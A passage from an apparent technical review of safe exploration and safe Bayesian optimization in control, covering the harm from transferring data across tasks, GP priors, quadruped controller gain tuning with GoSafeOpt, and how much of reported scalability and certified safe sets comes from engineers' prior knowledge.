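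Selecting which earlier data to use reduces the harm from unsuitable data but does not eliminate it. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) tests a learner that estimates the value of each action from recorded data, and compares its policy with one learned from the new task's data alone, in 30 runs at each of five sample sizes. Using all the earlier tasks made the policy clearly worse in 8 to 21 of the 30 runs, depending on the sample size. With selective transfer, this happened in 0 to 8 runs. Even with 170 samples, five runs were slightly worse than without transfer. More accurate value estimates did not always produce a better policy, so checking only prediction error can miss the harm. The experiments measured losses in reward and do not show how often transfer would break a safety constraint.

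Hvarfner and colleagues found that data from earlier tasks can do harm even when those tasks should be ideal. In one set of tests, each earlier function was a scaled and shifted copy of the new one. The standard joint GP still did worse on most of the five test functions than a GP that ignored the earlier data.

A safe learner has less information to detect such harm, because it can compare the two systems only inside the certified set. Hvarfner and colleagues estimate that the number of useful comparisons is at most (D/ℓ)ᵈ, where D is the diameter of the region, ℓ the lengthscale and d the number of settings. With two settings and a certified set two lengthscales across, the learner gets at most four useful comparisons, however many trials it runs. If the true correlation between the systems is 0.6, the standard error of the estimated correlation is then at least 0.27. Nearly one time in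 four, the estimate would exceed 0.8, the value at which the distant pendulum gain was certified earlier.

Lübsen and colleagues widen the band to allow for this uncertainty, but they assume their prior over correlations is correct. That assumption matters most when a learner jumps to a separate safe region, as in Li and colleagues' experiments with joint GPs. Hvarfner and colleagues list as an open problem the need for principled rules for declining transfer when there is too little earlier data to be informative.

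## How much of the scaling comes from the prior

When a safe exploration method runs on a large robot or trains a large neural network, the algorithm may have learned and certified only a small part, with engineers supplying the rest. Papers often call a method scalable because of the size of the robot or network. A problem can grow in four separate ways: in the number of inputs to the learned function, the number of states to certify, the number of samples needed, and the computing time. Each kind of prior knowledge reduces only some of these.

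### Four ways for a problem to be large

A four-legged robot with 12 motors has 24 motor variables, an angle and a velocity for each motor. A GP that learned how these variables respond to the 12 torques would have 36 inputs, and a certificate on a grid of ten points per axis would have to cover 10²⁴ states. If an engineer instead keeps the existing controller and tunes six of its gains, the GP has six inputs and the grid has a million settings.

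The number of samples depends mostly on the information gain γ, and therefore on the inputs and the kernel. Computing time depends on the number of samples and on how many states the program has to check, but it matters only if the machine has to wait for the result. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that their certification can run slowly in the background, because a controller that has passed it can be used indefinitely. The miniature race cars, by contrast, needed a new decision every 30 milliseconds.

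| Prior knowledge | Inputs to learn | States to certify | Samples | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model as prior mean | same | nearly the same | fewer, if it justifies a smaller B | nearly the same |
| Shorter list of inputs | fewer | same | fewer | less |
| Features from earlier tasks | same, but few coefficients | same | fewer | less per step, more beforehand |
| Whole prior or data from earlier tasks | same | same | fewer | usually more |
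| Backup policy | same | only those the learner reaches | fewer, if it also guides learning | less |
| Existing controller with a few gains | gains instead of states | gains instead of states | fewer | less |

Only the existing controller reduces all four, by narrowing what the certificate covers. A certified gain covers one task from one starting state, whereas a Lyapunov region covers every starting state inside it. Berkenkamp and colleagues list the gain's narrower coverage as a drawback of tuning gains by safe Bayesian optimization, along with the need to reset the system between trials.

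### Six gains on a four-legged robot

Widmer, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tuned the gains of a Unitree Go1 robot in this way. Its controller already contained a lot of physics. A planner computed paths for the body and feet from a simplified model of the robot, an inverted pendulum of variable height. A second program used a more detailed model to convert these paths into motor torques that stayed within the friction limits at the feet.

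These torques do not produce the desired motion on the real robot, mainly because the models leave out joint friction and the behaviour of the motors. The controller therefore adds a correction at each joint:

torque = model torque + k_p (desired angle − actual angle) + k_d (desired velocity − actual velocity)

The algorithm tunes only the gains k_p and k_d. With 12 motors there would be 24 gains, but Widmer and colleagues use the same gains for motors in the same position on each leg, which leaves six. Five more inputs describe the gait: how long a stride takes, what share of it a foot spends on the ground, and the timing of three of the legs. The user sets these, and the GP uses them to transfer what it learns from one gait to another. A trial is safe if the error in the joint angles stays below a limit throughout.

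The algorithm, a version of GoSafeOpt, alternates between two phases. In the local phase it works like SafeOpt, and it also records the states the robot passes through and the gains in use. In the global phase it tries gains outside the certified set. If the robot's state moves too far from all the recorded ones, the algorithm switches to the gains recorded with the nearest state. If no switch is needed, it adds the new gains to the safe set. This lets it reach safe gains that are separated from the starting point by unsafe ones.

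On the real robot, the algorithm tuned the gains for a trot and then for a crawl. It found good gains within 50 trials, and none of the three runs broke the constraint. The robot followed the planned joint angles much more closely with the tuned gains than with the initial ones. The best gains for trotting did not suit crawling, so it was worthwhile to tune again for the crawl.

Simulations suggest that the controller itself supplied much of the safety. GP-UCB, an optimizer with no safety check, started from the same safe gains and broke the constraint in only 4.7% of its trials for the trot and 8% for the crawl. Part of the reason is that the objective and the constraint both measure tracking error, so an optimizer that looks for good gains mostly finds safe ones. GoSafeOpt performed nearly as well as GP-UCB and had no violations in ten simulated runs, so its safety mechanism removed a risk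 of 5 to 8% per trial. That matters on expensive hardware, but it is a smaller achievement than keeping a 24-variable system safe from scratch.

### How the quadruped version departs from its theorem

Widmer and colleagues prove that their algorithm stays safe and finds nearly optimal gains, given initial safe gains, a known norm bound and known limits on slopes. The program they ran uses β = 16 and fixed lengthscales instead of calculated values. It runs ten trials in each local phase and five in each global phase, whereas the theorem requires local exploration to finish before global exploration starts.

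A β of 16 is very cautious. If one accurate trial gives a safety margin equal to the prior standard deviation, then with the Matérn kernel (ν = 3/2) and the hardware lengthscale of 0.3, the band certifies changes of up to about 0.011 in a single gain. Steps this small would not take the learner far in 50 trials, which suggests that much of the progress came from the global phase. Safety in that phase depends on switching in time, and the rule for switching is a distance threshold set by hand. The chosen settings allow the state to move up to 3.9 units from the nearest recorded state on the real robot but only 2.6 in simulation. Unless the units differ, the rule was looser on the real robot, where a fall could do damage. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that badly chosen settings for this rule can make the global phase unsafe.

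The theorem's guarantee of nearly optimal gains is also weaker than it appears. It applies only once n/(βγ) exceeds a constant. Widmer and colleagues argue that this eventually happens because γ grows more slowly than n, but β grows too. With six gains and this kernel, γ grows roughly as n^(2/3) and β roughly as the square root of γ, so βγ can grow as fast as n and the condition may never hold. The theorem's safety guarantee does not depend on this condition.

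### The main methods side by side

The table below compares the whole system in each test with the part the algorithm learned. The last row covers *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025), which uses a simulated vehicle to test a method that needs no nominal model.

| Method and test | Whole system | Learned function | Prior knowledge | Guarantee intact in the test? |
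|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues, pendulum | 2 state variables, 1 torque | 3 inputs | linear model, first controller | no, fixed β |
| Tonini and colleagues, water tanks | 3 levels, 3 valves | 3 inputs | linear model, first controller, 200 measurements | no, fixed β and a faulty theorem |
| Li and colleagues, car | 8 state variables, 2 commands | 3 inputs | car and tyre model | no certificate to begin with |
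| Lew and colleagues, space robot | free-flying robot with a payload | 32 coefficients per state variable | nominal model, learned features, safe starting set | partly, reachable states only sampled |
| Rothfuss and colleagues, positioning robot | robot with an existing controller | 3 gains | 8,000 earlier measurements | no theorem for the new task |
| Widmer and colleagues, four-legged robot | 24 motor variables, 12 torques | 6 gains, 5 gait settings | model-based controller, safe gains | no, β and switching rule set by hand |
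| Wendl and colleagues, race car | real car, 60 actions per second | dynamics, reward and cost | simulator, backup policy | no, neural networks instead of GPs |
| Fiedler and colleagues, LoSBO | test functions | 1 input | slope limit, noise limit | yes |
| Brogat-Motte and colleagues, vehicle | 4 state variables | 2 control angles, time | one safe control, resets, smoothness | no, too few trajectories |

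Of the methods in the table, only LoSBO was tested in a version that fully matched its proof. Its main test had one input and used a slope limit calculated from the true function. On the real robots, the algorithm either tuned a few gains or used models that the proof does not cover. None of these experiments shows a certificate covering the full state of a large machine in the form that was proved.

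### How much was certified at the start

For methods that certify a growing set of states, we can estimate the prior's share by dividing the set's initial size by its final size. In the polynomial test by Tonini and colleagues, the set grew from 3,993 points in the first iteration to 5,098 in the last, so 78% of the final set came from the nominal model, the kernel and the first 100 data points, and 22% came from the other 3,300 data points.

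Even this 22% is imprecise. The set shrank by 3% between the first and second iterations, although the GP's reported accuracy did not change. Its size therefore fluctuates by about 3% for reasons unrelated to learning, and it grew by no more than that after the fourth iteration. The 78% may also include wrongly certified states, because the band was unreliable at that stage.

For the water tanks, Tonini and colleagues give only the initial set, but the permitted range limits how far it could grow. According to their parameter list, all three levels had to stay between 0.12 and 0.30 m. The initial certificate already covered all of this range in tank 3, 99% of it in tank 2 and 48% in tank 1. A box around the certified levels could therefore at most about double in size, so the initial box made up at least 47% of the final one.

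Other papers report comparable figures for different quantities:

| Test | Quantity | Start | End | Share at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonini and colleagues, polynomial system | certified points | 3,993 | 5,098 | 78% |
| Li and colleagues, joint GP, one input | safe regions explored | 1 | 1.79 | 56% |
| Wendl and colleagues, real race car | reward | 1 (backup policy) | about 2 | about 50% |

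Berkenkamp and colleagues show their initial and final regions only in a figure. Widmer and colleagues plot the reward but do not report the size of the safe set. Brogat-Motte and colleagues say they do not analyse its size.

The prior can contribute a lot even when the share at the start is low. The joint GPs reached a second safe region because they had data from an earlier system there, so the prior supplied the growth as well as the starting point. The kernel also contributes to both. In the first pendulum example, the certified range was 0.88 after the first trial, about half of the 1.75 it reached after the third. With a lengthscale a tenth as long, the range after the first trial would have been a tenth as wide.

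A share can also be high because the initial set already contains nearly every state that any controller could keep safe, leaving little for exploration to add. This may happen when the nominal model is good and the motors are weak. Checking for it requires the size of the true safe set, which researchers can calculate in a simulation, but Tonini and colleagues do not report it.

### Experiments that vary the prior

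To isolate the prior's contribution, an experiment has to weaken the prior and keep the learner the same. The racing papers instead compare a nominal model with and without a GP, which shows what the learning added but not how the learner would have done with a worse model.

Some experiments do weaken the prior. Lew and colleagues replaced their learned features with random ones, and the space robot's success rate fell from about 93% to 60% at low noise. Kassraie and colleagues compared their learned kernel with the true one and with an average of all the candidates. Both experiments kept the rest of the method the same, so the differences came from the earlier tasks. Rothfuss and colleagues isolated the effect of the learned mean and kernel, but they gave their baselines the same searched hyperparameters, so their comparison doesn't measure the effect of that search.

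In their test with the smaller goal, Wendl and colleagues separated two uses of one prior policy, as a starting point for learning and as a backup. The starting point mattered more for learning speed. A learner that started from the prior policy succeeded even with only a brake as its backup, while learners that started from scratch failed with either backup. In the main comparisons, all the methods started from the same prior policy, so those results compare the algorithms and don't measure the effect of the prior.

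Widmer and colleagues tested SafeOpt and GoSafeOpt in simulation with and without data from an earlier gait, the trot. The versions that could use the trot data found better controller gains for the crawl. The team did not try a cruder model of the robot or worse initial gains, so it remains unknown how much the model-based controller contributed.

Tonini and colleagues compared eight kernels, including one that matched the residual exactly, but only on fixed datasets. They do not report how far the certified set would have grown with each kernel, and they used just one linear model per system. Berkenkamp and colleagues also used a single nominal model. Its contribution can be calculated from the pendulum parameters given earlier. At an angle of 0.5 radians, the model reduced the gravity term that the GP had to learn from 9.4 to 0.4 rad/s². It only halved the unknown motor coefficient, from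 26.7 to 13.3. A nominal mass of 0.14 kg instead of 0.1 kg would have reduced that coefficient to 1.9. Repeating the experiment with several nominal masses would show how strongly the number of measurements depends on the model.

Researchers can only compare stronger priors with weaker ones, because a learner with no prior at all would have no safe place to begin.

### Exploring without a model of the dynamics

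The method of Brogat-Motte and colleagues comes closest to the weak end of this range. It learns how a randomly disturbed system behaves under each of a family of controls. It assumes no nominal model, but it needs at least one control known to be safe, at least one that allows the system to return to its starting conditions, and upper limits on the norms of the safety and reset functions. It also assumes that the probability density of the state varies smoothly with the state, the time and the control.

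For each chosen control, the method runs many trajectories and estimates the probabilities that the system is in the safe region and that it ends where a reset is possible. Kernel regression extends these estimates to untried controls, with a confidence band much like a GP's. The method then chooses the most uncertain control among those whose lower limits on both probabilities are high enough.

The assumed smoothness does much of the work that a physical model does elsewhere. Let ν be the smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives the density has, n the number of state variables and N the number of controls tried. Up to constants and logarithms, the theorem requires

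N^((2ν + n)/(2ν − n))

trajectories for every control. With four state variables and 1,000 controls, that is about 250,000 trajectories per control if ν = 7, but 10¹⁵ if ν = 3. With twelve state variables, ν = 7 gives 10³⁹, and returning to 250,000 would take ν = 21. Brogat-Motte and colleagues say that enough smoothness can offset the effect of dimension, and the formula bears this out. But few engineers could justify 21 derivatives, least of all for a walking robot whose feet hit the ground. The paper leaves abrupt dynamics to future work.

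Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested their method on a simulated vehicle moving in a plane with a patch of strong random disturbance. Each control consisted of two directions of acceleration, so the regression's inputs were two angles and time. The run covered 1,000 controls, with 200 simulated trajectories to estimate the probabilities for each, or about 200,000 trajectories in total. This took less than 32 minutes on an ordinary computer, but flying a real drone that many times would be impractical. Berkenkamp and colleagues needed 50 measurements for their pendulum. The two tasks are not equivalent, because Brogat-Motte and colleagues learn a whole probability distribution, but the difference gives some idea of how much data a nominal model can save.

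The safety requirement restricted learning severely. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted probability of being safe, over controls from the whole range:

| Permitted risk | Error of predicted safety |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| no limit | 0.002 |

Always guessing a probability of 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25, so the three constrained learners did worse than a fixed guess. They probably underestimated the probability of safety, because the regression returns to zero far from its data. Without the limit, the same number of controls was enough for nearly perfect predictions, so the constrained learners did badly because they were not allowed to try most of the controls.

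Even this test contains some physics. The vehicle's acceleration responds directly to the control, a damping term limits its speed, and after six seconds a ready-made feedback controller steers it back towards the start. Brogat-Motte and colleagues also clip the controls to keep the vehicle inside the safe region, so some of its safety came from the design of the controls.

The certificate is also weaker than it sounds, because it limits the probability of being outside the safe region at each moment, not the probability of ever leaving it. If a different tenth of the trajectories were outside at each of ten moments, every trajectory would leave the region once, but the control would still count as 90% safe.

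### Restated assumptions or tested physics

A sceptic could conclude from these figures that a safety certificate mostly reflects what the engineers assumed. In the polynomial test, most of the certified set was there at the start. In the first pendulum example, the assumed bound B made up 2 of the 2.44 standard deviations in the tighter form of the band. Engineers chose the kernel, the first controller and the range of gains, and if one of these choices is wrong, the proof guarantees nothing about the real machine. The sceptic would therefore say that calling such a method scalable credits the algorithm with the engineers' work.

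The opposite reading is that these methods are meant to use prior knowledge. Brogat-Motte and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem, by which no learning is possible without assumptions, and their results show how little a safe learner can explore when it knows little. Physics is also better tested than anything a robot could learn in 50 trials. It would be wasteful to make the four-legged robot rediscover the laws of motion when the real gaps are joint friction and motor behaviour. The data still add information that the assumptions lack. In the first pendulum example, the norm bound certified no new gain until the engineer had run a trial.

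Whether a certificate does more than restate its assumptions depends on which assumptions it uses. An engineer can weigh a pendulum, measure the distance between a car's axles and derive from geometry which equations are exact. These assumptions are supported by evidence independent of the exploration run, so a certificate that combines them with new data is more than a restatement. The norm bound and the lengthscale rarely have such evidence, yet the width of the band depends directly on them.

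In gain tuning, the two kinds of assumption are barely connected. The safety proof by Widmer and colleagues treats the robot as an unknown function from gains to safety margins, so it does not use the physics in the controller. The physical model makes it more likely that the initial gains are safe and that the margin varies smoothly, but nobody derived the norm bound or the slope limits from that model. Deriving them from it, as Fiedler and colleagues suggest for LoSBO, would bring the engineers' best-tested knowledge into the certificate.
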